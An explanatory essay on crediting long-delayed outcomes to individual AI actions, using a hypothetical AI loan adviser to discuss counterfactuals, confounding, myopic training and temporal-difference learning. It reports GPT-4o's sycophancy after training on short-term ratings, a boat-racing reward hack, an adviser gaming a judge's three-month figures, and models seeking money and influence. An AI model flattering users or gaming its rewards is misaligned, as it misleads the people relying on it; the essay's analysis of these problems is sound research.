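# Attributing long-delayed real-world outcomes to individual AI actions

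## What it means to credit a late outcome to one action

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later outcome. Machine learning researchers first met it in board games, where a program makes dozens of moves and learns only at the end whether it has won. The problem is harder when an AI system gives advice, writes a plan or makes a decision in ordinary life, because the outcome may come years later, after many other causes have shaped it. Solving it would let developers train AI systems on the eventual effects of their actions on people, instead of having to use something that arrives sooner.

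Suppose an AI adviser tells the owners of small firms either to borrow now or to wait. It tells one owner to borrow, and she takes out a loan and is still in business two years later. To credit the advice with the firm's survival, we would have to know that the firm would have closed if the adviser had told her to wait, and the firm's accounts can't show that.

Suppose also that the developer assigned each firm's advice at random, and that after two years 70% of the firms told to borrow were still trading, compared with 68% of the firms told to wait. The developer can now estimate the advice's average effect, but it still knows very little about the effect on the one owner, since more than two thirds of firms survived on the opposite advice.

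### Training on rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, that training tries to increase. The policy is the rule that chooses an action in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the trained model itself, and an action may be a whole reply or a single word of one. In the Communications of the ACM interview *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton, who developed much of the field with Andrew Barto, stresses that the learner finds out from the reward whether its action was good or bad, but never what it should have done instead.

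OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training procedure for the models behind ChatGPT. The developers give the model a prompt and it writes several responses. They rate each response by a mix of reward signals (whether it is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it), then adjust the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. After many repetitions, the model comes to behave in the ways that earned good ratings.

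The reward then depends on when the rating happens. The horizon is the time between an action and the last outcome that training takes into account. The loan adviser might get a thumbs-up within minutes, and the developer might learn within days whether the owner applied for the loan. With a one-week horizon, advice to take a loan earns the same reward whether the loan later saves the firm or ruins it, as long as the owner liked the advice.

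Quick feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. After the launch the model flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and within days OpenAI began to withdraw it. OpenAI suspects that the new signal was one of several changes that together caused the problem, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But in its first diagnosis, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That fault came to light over a weekend, whereas a run of bad loans would take two years to show, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the adviser several times.

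The obvious remedy, waiting two years and using the firm's survival as the reward, brings back the credit assignment problem from the board games. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem's name to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how a program that wins a game should divide the credit among the many decisions that led to the win. Minsky considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but thought this would work only where the decisions hardly depend on one another.

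Developers of language models still face a version of this problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for models that take 10 to 100 or more steps on a task and get one reward at the end, for success or failure. The simplest methods spread that reward evenly across the steps, so if the task fails, one wrong step near the start gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound steps after it.

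The loan adviser has less control over the outcome than a chess player, because most of what decides whether a small firm survives two years (the owner's skill, the rent, a competitor across the road) has nothing to do with the adviser, while nearly everything that decides a chess game happens on the board. Pignatelli and colleagues expect this to be usual as reinforcement learning moves towards real-world tasks, with the agent's actions accounting for a shrinking part of the outcome and good decisions becoming hard to tell from luck.

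### The outcome that nobody sees

Statisticians have an exact way to state what is missing. For each firm, write Y(borrow) for what happens if the adviser tells it to borrow: 1 if the firm is still trading after two years, 0 if it is not. Write Y(wait) for what happens if the adviser tells the same firm, at the same moment, to wait. These are the firm's two potential outcomes, and the effect of the advice on that firm is the difference

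Y(borrow) − Y(wait).

The effect of advising a firm to borrow is the difference between its outcome with that advice and its outcome without it, where survival counts as 1 and failure as 0. The difference is 1 if the advice saves the firm, −1 if it ruins the firm, and 0 if the firm would have gone the same way regardless. Each firm gets one piece of advice, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes. The other is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the action had been different and everything before it the same. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the inability to observe both outcomes the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

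Jerzy Neyman set out the idea, before it had its name, in a 1923 Polish paper translated into English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990). Neyman wanted to compare crop varieties sown on the plots of one field. He imagined an urn for each variety, holding one ball per plot with that plot's "unknown potential yield" written on it. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes the balls for that plot from all the others. Half a century later, Donald Rubin extended the scheme from designed experiments to the study of causes in general, and Holland's paper gave it the form that most statisticians now learn.

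Holland holds that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. "The advice kept the firm alive" is therefore incomplete until someone adds "compared with advice to wait" or "compared with no advice at all", and the effect may differ between the two. Holland also counts as causes only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment. A teacher's coaching qualifies, but a student's own decision to study is less clear because nobody can straightforwardly assign it. By the same reasoning, the action to credit here is the advice, not the loan, because a developer can choose what the adviser tells an owner, but the owner chooses whether to go to the bank.

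Holland describes two ways around the missing number. One is to assume that things stay the same. A person who flicks a light switch off and on again in effect sees both outcomes, because the room has not changed in between. Software often allows this. Zhang shows that if a developer can restore the exact state before an action, run the task from there with both the actual action and an alternative, and keep the rest of the procedure the same, the average difference between the runs is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. This can't be done with a firm that has received advice, because no one can return the firm to its earlier state.

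The other way is to estimate the effect over many firms instead of on one. The average effect is the mean difference in outcome between taking an action and taking the alternative. In the loan example it is 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02, or two more surviving firms per hundred. This figure is the share of firms that the advice saves minus the share that it ruins, and the average alone does not reveal either share. Two more survivors per hundred could mean two firms saved and none ruined, or twelve saved and ten ruined. Neyman had the same problem when comparing crop varieties. The formula for the comparison's precision required the correlation between two varieties' yields on the same plot, but no plot ever grows both, so Neyman could only assume a value.

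### Confounding and what randomization does about it

The two-point figure has a causal meaning only because the advice was assigned at random. In ordinary use, the adviser would read a firm's accounts before choosing its advice, and would presumably recommend borrowing to healthy firms more often than to shaky ones. Healthy firms are also more likely to survive. The firm's health is then a confounder, meaning that it influences both the action and the outcome. Records of such an adviser could show firms that borrowed doing far better than firms that waited, even if the advice made no difference or did harm.

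The survival gap in ordinary records is the sum of two parts. One is the average effect of the advice on the firms that the adviser told to borrow. The other is the gap that would have existed between the two groups even if the adviser had told every firm to wait. Holland writes out this sum for the simple case where the effect is the same for everyone. Records contain only the total, which is not enough to work out the size of each part.

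Random assignment removes the second part, because a coin toss is unrelated to a firm's cash flow, the owner's temper or anything else, recorded or not. The firms told to borrow and the firms told to wait are then alike on average, apart from chance differences, so the simple difference between their survival rates estimates the average effect. When random assignment isn't possible, the analyst has to find the confounders, adjust for them and hope that none is missing. Rubin (1972), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Experimental and Observational Studies*, advised researchers to randomize whenever they could, but considered it reasonable, and in many cases necessary, to use carefully controlled data without randomization.

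Zhang gives a small proof that when records are missing something, they may not show even whether an action helps or harms. In terms of loans, suppose the adviser relies on something that the records omit, tells half the firms to borrow and half to wait, and every firm survives. Borrowing is good advice if the firms told to borrow would have failed if they had waited, while the rest were safe either way. It is bad advice if the firms told to wait would have failed if they had borrowed, while the borrowers were safe either way. The records are identical in both cases, so more of them would not help. Zhang built the example to be as awkward as possible, and it does not follow that real records are usually this uninformative.

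### Three questions that sound like one

People who ask whether an AI system's advice "worked" may be asking any of these:

- Does the new version of the adviser keep more firms alive than the old one?
- Among firms of a certain kind, say those with steady sales and little debt, does telling them to borrow keep more of them alive than telling them to wait?
- Did telling this firm to borrow keep this firm alive?

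An A/B test like OpenAI's compares the effects of two versions of a model on whatever outcome the developer measures. It can't show which of the thousands of differences between the versions affected that outcome. The overall result can also be good even if some people received bad advice.

An average effect can hide harm to some users, as an experiment with an AI business adviser shows. Researchers recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya and gave a random half of them a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp from May to November 2023 (described in their article *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, *MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East*). The other half got an online training guide. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenues or profits. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the formal write-up, reports that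 owners who had been doing poorly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

Even this doesn't answer the question about kinds of advice, because the experiment randomized only who got the adviser, not what it told them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, weak and strong owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, but acted on different suggestions. The weaker owners tended to choose generic ones, such as cutting prices and buying advertising. That is a plausible explanation for why the adviser hurt them, but the experiment did not randomize price-cutting, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the split in profits.

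Whether the advice saved this one firm is a different kind of question. Holland separates the effects of causes, which experiments measure, from the causes of effects, which people look for after something has happened. The survival rates of 70% and 68% are relevant to the probability that the advice saved a given survivor, but they do not determine it. Training may need only the average effect over many similar replies, even though a developer who rewards one reply because one firm survived may seem to need the answer for that firm.

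### Where the disagreement lies

There are four plausible positions on training with late outcomes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that late outcomes are out of reach for present methods, since a business or an election takes months or years and nobody can rerun it thousands of times with the model's actions varied. Barto and Sutton's work suggests that a program can use learned predictions to credit earlier actions, because, as Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work* explains, it can treat a rise in its own forecast of the final result as an immediate reward. A third position is that developers should randomly vary which model or advice users get in real use, then assign credit based on the later outcomes. The fourth is that early measurements, such as a firm's sales after three months, can stand in for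 the late outcome if they predict it well enough.

These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether confounding can still produce the wrong answer when records from ordinary use are plentiful and detailed but actions were chosen without any randomization. The second is how many firms a developer would have to follow, and for how long, to distinguish a two-point difference from chance. The third is whether credit can be assigned to a single piece of advice, and whether training requires it.

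## The case that late outcomes cannot be used for training

In June 2026 Patel asked why AI models had improved so much more slowly at operating a computer, by clicking through websites and filling in forms, than at writing software. Success is easy to check in both cases, but Patel argues that the model also needs to attempt the same task many times from the same starting point. A developer who wants a model to add a missing feature to a program can make a thousand identical copies of the program, have the model work on each, and reinforce what it did in the successful attempts. Nobody can do that with Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would spot the bots and block them.

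Slow progress at computer use is weak evidence on its own. Patel mentions other handicaps, such as the shortage of good images and video in models' early training, and expects fast progress once AI can build accurate copies of Gmail, Slack and other common applications. Patel worries more about tasks that nobody can copy, like building a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected.

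Reduced to steps, the argument goes like this:

- Present models need a very large number of attempts at a task before they get better at it.
- To find out which action worked, a developer has to run many attempts from the same starting point and vary the action.
- Nobody can return a business or an election to its starting point, or build a faithful copy of it.
- Each attempt takes months or years.

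The loan adviser's problem fits this description. If every step of the argument holds, whether firms survive is of no use for training the adviser, but some steps are stronger than others.

### Attempts and replays

Training a model with present methods takes a great many attempts. Patel says models learn from training examples a millionth as efficiently as a person does, though this is a round figure and not a measurement. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes the same pattern. Models learn mathematics and coding by working on many similar problems many times, and the harder the problem, the less a developer can arrange repeated attempts or parallel copies.

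Yet the same models learn quickly within a single session. An adviser can use a firm's accounts as soon as it has read them, but it holds them in temporary memory, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change. Patel compares the two for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The temporary memory grows by 320 kilobytes for every token, or word fragment, that the model reads, whereas training stored about 0.075 bits per token in the weights, some 35 million times less. Storage is a crude measure of learning, but the comparison suggests why a model can learn about a firm's affairs in minutes and still need a huge number of examples to change permanently.

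Patel discusses on-policy self-distillation as one remedy. A copy of the model with the full record of a long session serves as the teacher, and the developer trains the ordinary model to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the record. This needs no final reward, and every token provides some information about what to change. But the method can transfer only what the teacher has inferred. If the developer adds to the record two years later that the firm survived, the teacher still has to infer whether the advice contributed, and it has no more evidence than anyone else about what would have happened without the advice.

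Patel sketches how this might work at the end of 2027. An AI works alongside a user for a week, and the user then gives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-up, the model absorbs what it learned. This scheme has a horizon of one week and relies on user ratings, a kind of signal that OpenAI suspects helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

As for replays, they are a good way to learn which action worked, but they aren't the only way. The randomized comparison of loan advice found its two-point difference without taking any firm back to its first day. What replays offer is precision. Write p for a firm's own chance of surviving on a given piece of advice, as its circumstances stand on the day it gets that advice, and Y for whether it survives (1 or 0). The variance of survival among firms that get the same advice then has two parts:

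Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

The term Var(p) comes from differences between firms, some of which were always more likely to last. The other term, the average of p(1 − p), comes from luck after the advice. Replaying the same firm removes the differences between firms but not the luck. If circumstances fully determined whether each firm lasted, every p would be 0 or 1, and a single replay with the opposite advice would show exactly what the advice did to that firm. If every firm had the same 70% chance, the developer would learn no more from replaying one firm than from following a new one.

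Coding tasks sit close to the first extreme, since the same code normally passes or fails the same tests every time. Small firms are presumably somewhere in between, but without replays nobody can tell exactly where. Late outcomes are still informative, though the lack of replays makes them harder to learn from. Patel's own complaint is about this difficulty. He says that models need to become far better at learning from scarce data, without claiming that the data contain nothing to learn.

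### Copying the world

Developers have already simulated more kinds of work than Patel's examples suggest. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that makes training data and simulated workplaces for AI labs. To teach a model about cross-border buyouts, for instance, a supplier hires an expert in such deals, who assembles the documents and spreadsheets a buyer would use and writes down what counts as success. Labs buy thousands of these exercises, and a model can repeat each as often as the lab likes. But each attempt is scored against the expert's criteria, without waiting to see whether a buyout makes money.

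Tom Reed doubts that better simulations can close this gap. In the essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Reed argues that in many fields the necessary information does not exist until people act. A simulated firm needs simulated customers, but real customers reveal what they want only when they buy or decline to buy, so developers cannot collect that information in advance. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek and admits to being unsure of it. The essay's example is the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes about twelve hours to play. Reed spends weeks planning each game alone, but the plans become useless within minutes of playing with others.

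The argument shows that a simulator will be wrong in places, but an imperfect simulator can still be useful if it ranks the options correctly. That is hard in the loan adviser's case because the real survival rates are close, at 70% after advice to borrow and 68% after advice to wait. A simulator that put the first rate at 67% and got the second exactly right would train the adviser to tell firms to wait.

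Automatic grading goes wrong even where the work is easy to copy. Reed cites SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software and a program checks the repairs. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that the program accepts.

A model might also build its own simulator from a little real experience. According to Patel, the game-playing program EfficientZero would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if each had two hours of practice, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. Patel calls the equivalent for office work "dreaming" and considers it much more speculative, since an Atari game is far easier to simulate than a workplace. The loan adviser would also need data to learn its simulator from, and direct evidence about two-year survival takes two years to collect.

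The wait for results matters less than it first appears, because once an adviser has been in use for two years, outcomes arrive every day from advice it gave two years earlier. But those outcomes are out of date, since interest rates will have moved and a newer model will probably be giving the advice. Patel points out that learning in a world that keeps changing and can't be reset is a known open problem in reinforcement learning. Learning from an older model's actions is a more familiar difficulty. Developers already face it on a small scale, because long attempts finish at different times and the model has changed by the time the slow ones finish. In Lambert's optimistic scenario, developers solve this second problem.

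### Training on very long tasks

Lambert has doubts about horizons much shorter than two years. When he wrote in Interconnects, training typically had a model produce 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer on a mathematics or coding problem, and then rewarded the answer. People were discussing tasks, such as scientific experiments, that would take one million to 100 million tokens and whose results might take hours or days to arrive. Training would then have to adjust every token based on a single reward at the end.

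Many researchers once thought that models would need rewards for each intermediate step to learn mathematics and coding, but simpler training on final answers worked better. That is a reason to try training on late outcomes. Lambert asks whether the simple methods will work at all on much longer tasks. He worries, among other things, that as rewards get sparser, training has more room to change the intermediate steps in ways that raise the score unnoticed. He leans slightly towards pessimism because research on such tasks is coming to resemble robotics, where training a whole system on its final result is not the leading method.

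Lambert also considers OpenAI's announcement of Deep Research, which searches the web at length and writes a report, using millions of tokens for a single question. OpenAI said in the announcement that it had trained Deep Research on tasks involving a browser and programming tools, with the same methods it used for its earlier reasoning model, o1. Lambert infers that training made the model more reliable at the individual parts of a research project, and that it can carry out the whole project because it is prompted well and left to run for a long time. He thinks the same is likely true of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

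This is a careful reading of a few sentences of publicity, and it describes 2025. The methods Zhang surveyed in 2026 reward whole tasks on their final result, so training now does at least some of what Lambert doubted. But those tasks still finish inside a computer, and a developer can rerun them. If Lambert is right about Deep Research, a comparable loan adviser would be a model trained to read accounts, compare interest rates and write clear letters, but nobody would ever have scored its advice on what happened to the firm.

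### Learning on the job

Patel and Reed both conclude that AI has to learn from real use. Patel says that AI labs spend 30% to 50% of their computing power on serving users and learn almost nothing from it, although serving users is where a model finds out how an organization works and what mistakes the model tends to make there. Reed thinks that most of the data a model would need for practice don't exist yet in any form. People have written a great deal about raising money or negotiating, but they have left few records of the steps themselves. Reed says, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (GitHub is a site where programmers store their code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a young company).

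Reed's example of the card game Dominion suggests that advice is no exception, even though it is text and models have read plenty of it. Claude, Anthropic's model, has read a lot about Dominion strategy and writes persuasively about it, but is not very good at the game. Its training rewarded advice that looks good, and nobody had checked whether the advice won games. An AI loan adviser trained on business books and columns would have the same weakness.

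If real use is the only source of practice, skill at such work will arrive slowly and field by field. Reed expects the owners of data about real economic activity to gain bargaining power, and thinks AI companies may take over whole lines of business to learn them. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly says that models will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organizations, and that this limits how fast they can improve. In the same discussion, Ajeya Cotra asks whether better transfer from fields with plentiful data could overcome this limit.

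Using the adviser in ten thousand firms produces ten thousand outcomes, but it doesn't let anyone rerun a single firm. If learning required replays, real use wouldn't supply them either. Patel and Reed therefore need a further assumption. It might be that models will become much better at learning from a few cases, as Patel argues, or that work in real organizations yields useful corrections long before the final result. The second is plausible for many jobs (an accountant hears about a wrong figure within days) but less plausible for a decision to borrow.

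Lambert also objects that people may not want models to learn on the job. The feeds on services like TikTok already learn continually from their users. He thinks it would be dangerous for a far more capable model to adjust itself to each person through private conversation on a company's behalf.

In November, Patel (2026) revised the forecast of slow progress, predicting in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. One reason for the change was mathematics, where AI had gone from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours.

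Patel has not withdrawn the premise about replays. Rapid progress in mathematics is what we would expect if the premise is true, since proofs are as easy to attempt repeatedly and check as any task. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive. But Patel now thinks AI research has enough checkable measures of progress for models to become very good at it, and that they would then discover better ways of learning that work in every field. Patel cites the transformer as a precedent, since its inventors built it for translation and it became the design behind today's language models.

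Reed's essay had already disputed this step, arguing that researchers need to try two learning methods on a varied set of real problems to tell which is better, and that a data center doesn't have such a set. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, adds that most of the work is in defining a measure that a model can't game. Patel replies with examples: how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. These are sensible tests of general ability, but none of them involves a long wait or depends on other people's choices. A model could do well on all of them and still give loan advice no better than today's, though it would probably have learned something useful about business.

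Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, goes further in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from November. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that leave people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If so, AI could become extremely powerful without training on late outcomes. A developer who wanted to know whether its advice keeps small firms open would still have to count how many stayed open.

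### Judging the advice instead of the outcome

If late outcomes are so hard to use, developers could train without them. A person or another model could read each piece of advice as soon as the adviser gives it and score it by its expected consequences. The adviser would get its reward the same day, and the score would already assign credit to that piece of advice.

AI safety researchers argued about this at length in the early 2020s, under the name of myopic training, meaning training in which each action earns only its immediate score. The name can mislead. Suppose the judge gives action a in situation s the score M(s, a). For any such score, there is an ordinary reward, spread out over time, that makes the same actions best:

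R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the situation that follows, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The reward for a step is its own score minus the discounted score of the best step available next. If the model takes the best action at every later step, the later scores cancel when the rewards are added up, leaving the score of the first action. So a judge who scores advice by its effect over two years gives the adviser the same reason to think two years ahead as a reward after two years would, except that the judge has to predict the consequences.

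Judging actions in advance is attractive because a judge can stop obvious nonsense. In a well-known case, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets, because this scored more points than finishing the race. A person scoring each move would not have approved of the circles. Supporters of judging in advance expect a small mistake in a judge's approval to do limited harm, whereas a small mistake in a reward for final results can push a capable model towards disaster. Critics reply that the judge may be scoring actions by the same results that the faulty reward measured, in which case the same mistakes come back.

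Scoring actions before their outcomes are known requires a judge who already knows what works. DeepMind could score the games of its Go program, AlphaGo, using only the rule for who had won. To score each move in advance, its developers would have had to understand Go about as well as the program eventually did. David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton argue more generally that training on people's judgments of actions caps a model's performance at what the judges already understand. This is one reason they prefer rewards based on measured consequences. If the judges don't recognize a better strategy, they give it a low score, and the model learns to avoid it.

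Supporters reply that the judge could be a person with several AI assistants, or a person listening to two models argue for opposite conclusions. Such a judge could stay ahead of the model in training, which would raise the cap, perhaps by a lot. The judge would still lack facts that nobody has, and the loan example depends on such a fact. A sensible banker can tell the adviser not to recommend a loan at a ruinous rate, but no banker could spot a two-point difference in survival by reading the advice unless somebody had already followed the firms.

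As a compromise, the judge can wait for some of the consequences, such as the firm's sales after three months, before scoring the actions. The judge then has less to predict, but the adviser has a reason to influence what the judge will see, for example by recommending heavy discounts in the third month. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because training would favor whatever advice made the three-month figures look good.

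### Checking the steps

Developers can also break a long task into steps that someone can check straight away. The loan adviser has to read the accounts correctly, work out whether the firm could meet its repayments, and state the terms of the loan accurately. An accountant or another model could score each of these within minutes, and one bad step would no longer lower the scores of the sound ones.

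How far this argument applies depends on whether the task can be split into independent parts. METR, an organization that tests AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. In such work, the value of a step depends on what comes later, so a judge who looks at the step alone will miss its value.

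The history Lambert describes also counts against step-by-step rewards, since training on final answers overtook them in mathematics and coding. But that comparison was possible only because the final answers were easy to check, so it is a poor guide to cases where they aren't. The problem with using step-by-step rewards for loans is that every step of the adviser's analysis may be correct without showing whether firms with those accounts do better by borrowing. Judging the final recommendation requires evidence from past firms about how good such recommendations are.

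A model may have acquired some of that knowledge from its training text, since much of what banks and economists have found out about loans is in print. People don't learn to plan over decades by trial and error either. Starting from this published knowledge is reasonable and probably better than using a crude reward, but the adviser also starts with whatever mistakes the banks have made.

### From short tasks to long ones

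The remaining option is to train on tasks with quick results and rely on the skill carrying over to slow ones. By 2022, safety researchers had worked out several ways a model trained on outcomes up to 100 days away might handle outcomes 10,000 days away, or about 27 years. It could chain short forecasts together. It could reason from general facts about the world, most of which hold over any period. It could learn to build plans for days out of plans for hours, and plans for weeks out of plans for days, and might then extend the method to months and years. Or it could collect money and influence, which are useful for almost any purpose, and decide later how to use them. Training on gradually longer tasks would also weed out ways of thinking that worked only over short periods.

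Some researchers who thought this likely to work were concerned about it, because a model that carries its skills over to longer periods may also carry over its aims. If training rewarded the adviser for pleasing owners within a week, a version that planned further ahead might become very good at keeping them pleased for two years, whether or not they stayed solvent.

Since that debate, models have become able to do much longer pieces of work. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The time horizon reflects how hard a task the model can do, not how late an outcome training takes into account. It was about 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in March 2022, and about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's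 Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Measurements for long tasks were already uncertain, since METR (2026) had reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

The growth in task length shows that models in 2026 are not stuck on tasks of a few minutes, but it is weaker evidence that skill carries over from short tasks to long ones. Developers trained on longer tasks during the same years, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from skill carrying over. METR's tasks are also mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people score the work as a whole. Models also usually finish several times faster than people, so a task that takes an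 expert 16 hours may take a model an afternoon, after which the developer can score it and start again.

Patel took a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a hint that the carrying over is limited. Amodei said a model may get worse if its developer trains it on short texts and then runs it on long ones. Patel admits to perhaps reading too much into this. The remark concerns how much text a model can handle, not how many months ahead it can plan.

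The loans pose a more definite problem for a chain of short forecasts. If firms failed at a constant rate, 70% survival over two years would mean that about 98.5% of the remaining firms survived each month, and 68% survival would mean about 98.4%. The gap between good and bad advice is then roughly 0.12 of a percentage point a month, and a forecaster with a slightly larger error could rank the bad advice above the good. The failure rate is also unlikely to be constant. A loan provides cash on the first day and the repayments come later, so a model trained only on the early months would probably recommend borrowing too often.

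## The case for learned predictions of the final outcome

A developer can also train a model to predict two-year survival itself, using firms whose two years are over, and run it every month on firms that are still going. When a firm's predicted survival rises or falls, the adviser gets feedback on its latest advice before the two years are up. Sutton gave essentially this answer in 2025 when Patel asked him, in *Richard Sutton*, how an AI could learn from founding a startup that pays off after ten years. In chess, Sutton said, a player who takes an opponent's piece becomes more confident of winning, and "that increase in your belief immediately reinforces the move". A founder who makes progress also becomes more confident of success, and that change rewards the steps that led to it.

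The method has a good record in games. Sutton points out that Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, used it to beat the world's best players, and that AlphaZero used it too. AlphaGo instead learned from the final result of each game, which is practical when a game takes minutes.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose basing the reward for the final outcome on measured results, such as resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant or exam results for a language tutor. A separate neural network would choose and combine the measurements to suit the user's request, and users' reports of their satisfaction would correct its choices over time. A loan adviser might then be rewarded for a combination of the firm's survival and the owner's income, since an owner who keeps a dying firm open for two years on borrowed money may end up worse off.

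This proposal specifies what to reward, but not how much of the result the agent caused. A pupil's exam result, for example, also depends on the teacher and the textbook. User corrections are another weak point, because if owners report their satisfaction within a week, the network that defines the reward learns from the same early impressions that a thumbs-up button would record.

### Temporal-difference learning

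A value function is a learned prediction of the final outcome from the present situation. In general, V(s) is the expected sum of future rewards from situation s if the policy doesn't change. Suppose the loan adviser's only reward comes at month 24, and is 1 if the firm is still trading and 0 if it isn't. V(s) is then the probability that a firm in situation s will still be trading at month 24.

Temporal-difference learning compares predictions made at successive moments. At every step, the program computes an error:

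δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward that arrived during the step, V(now) is the prediction before the step, and V(next) is the prediction after it. We set the discount γ to 1 for now, so later rewards count in full. Suppose the adviser advises a firm when its predicted chance of survival is 0.68. A month later, the firm has won a large client and the prediction is 0.75. No reward has arrived yet, so the error is 0 + 0.75 − 0.68 = 0.07.

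The program makes the advice more likely in similar situations, in proportion to the 0.07. It also uses the 0.07 to correct the earlier prediction. This firm has done better than expected, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction for the earlier situation rises by a tenth of that amount, from 0.68 to 0.687.

Now suppose the prediction drops to 0.71 when a supplier raises its prices, and the firm survives. The three errors are 0.07, −0.04 and 0.29, which add up to 0.32, the final outcome (1) minus the first prediction (0.68). If the firm had closed, they would have added up to −0.68. The predictions in between always cancel, so they affect only how the credit is spread over the months. The total still depends on what finally happened.

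The value function learns backwards from the end. At first only its predictions for the last month improve, because only they have a real outcome to compare with. The predictions for month 23 then improve by comparison with those for month 24, and so on back to the first day. Once this is done, a developer can score a new version of the adviser within weeks, using what earlier firms revealed. (Economists build a related kind of prediction, the surrogate index, from several early measurements.)

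Many developers of language models have stopped using value functions, partly because value functions are hard to train on long texts. According to Zhang's survey, the popular method GRPO instead has the model attempt the same prompt several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. That works for a mathematics problem, which a model can attempt sixteen times, but a firm gets only one attempt. A value function can supply the missing comparison by learning from other firms, so Sutton's answer suits real outcomes better than GRPO does.

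### When the client would have come anyway

Suppose the client had already chosen the firm before the owner consulted the adviser, and would have signed no matter what the owner did. The advice still gets +0.07 of credit, because the rule credits whatever action came just before the good news.

The formula doesn't correct this mistake for a single firm, but the mistake can cancel out over many firms. Say that half the firms in this situation win such a client within a month, regardless of the advice, and their predicted chance of survival rises to 0.75. The other half win no client, and their predicted chance falls to 0.61. The average is still 0.68, the original prediction, so the advice gets +0.07 half the time and −0.07 the other half, which averages to zero.

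What remains after averaging is called the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the expected outcome after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take there. If 70% of firms in a given situation survive after advice to borrow and 68% survive after advice to wait, and the adviser gives each half the time, then V is 0.69. Advice to borrow therefore has an advantage (Q − V) of 0.01, and advice to wait has an advantage of −0.01. If the value function is exact, the average temporal-difference error after an action equals its advantage. A client whose outcome differs from the average adds noise to the training but doesn't bias it.

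This works only if the firms being compared match on everything that influenced both the advice and the outcome. Temporal-difference learning spreads credit over time, but it doesn't remove confounding. Suppose the owner mentioned the client in a message, the adviser recommended a loan for that reason, and the value function never received the message. Clients would then arrive more often after advice to borrow, and borrowing would get the credit no matter how many firms the developer averaged over.

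The advantage of a piece of advice also differs from its correctness. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a small task in which the first action settles the result. Every later action is optimal because nothing can go wrong, but none contributes to the success. Similarly, sound advice to a firm that is already certain to survive deserves no credit for the firm's survival.

### Crediting actions over long delays

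Developers usually set γ slightly below 1, which multiplies a reward's weight by γ for every step between the action and the reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward keeps 79% of its weight over 24 monthly steps. If every message and every event in the firm's records counts as a step, there may be 1,000 steps between the advice and the outcome, and the reward keeps only about 0.004% of its weight. The +0.07 for winning a client at the start then shrinks to about 0.000003.

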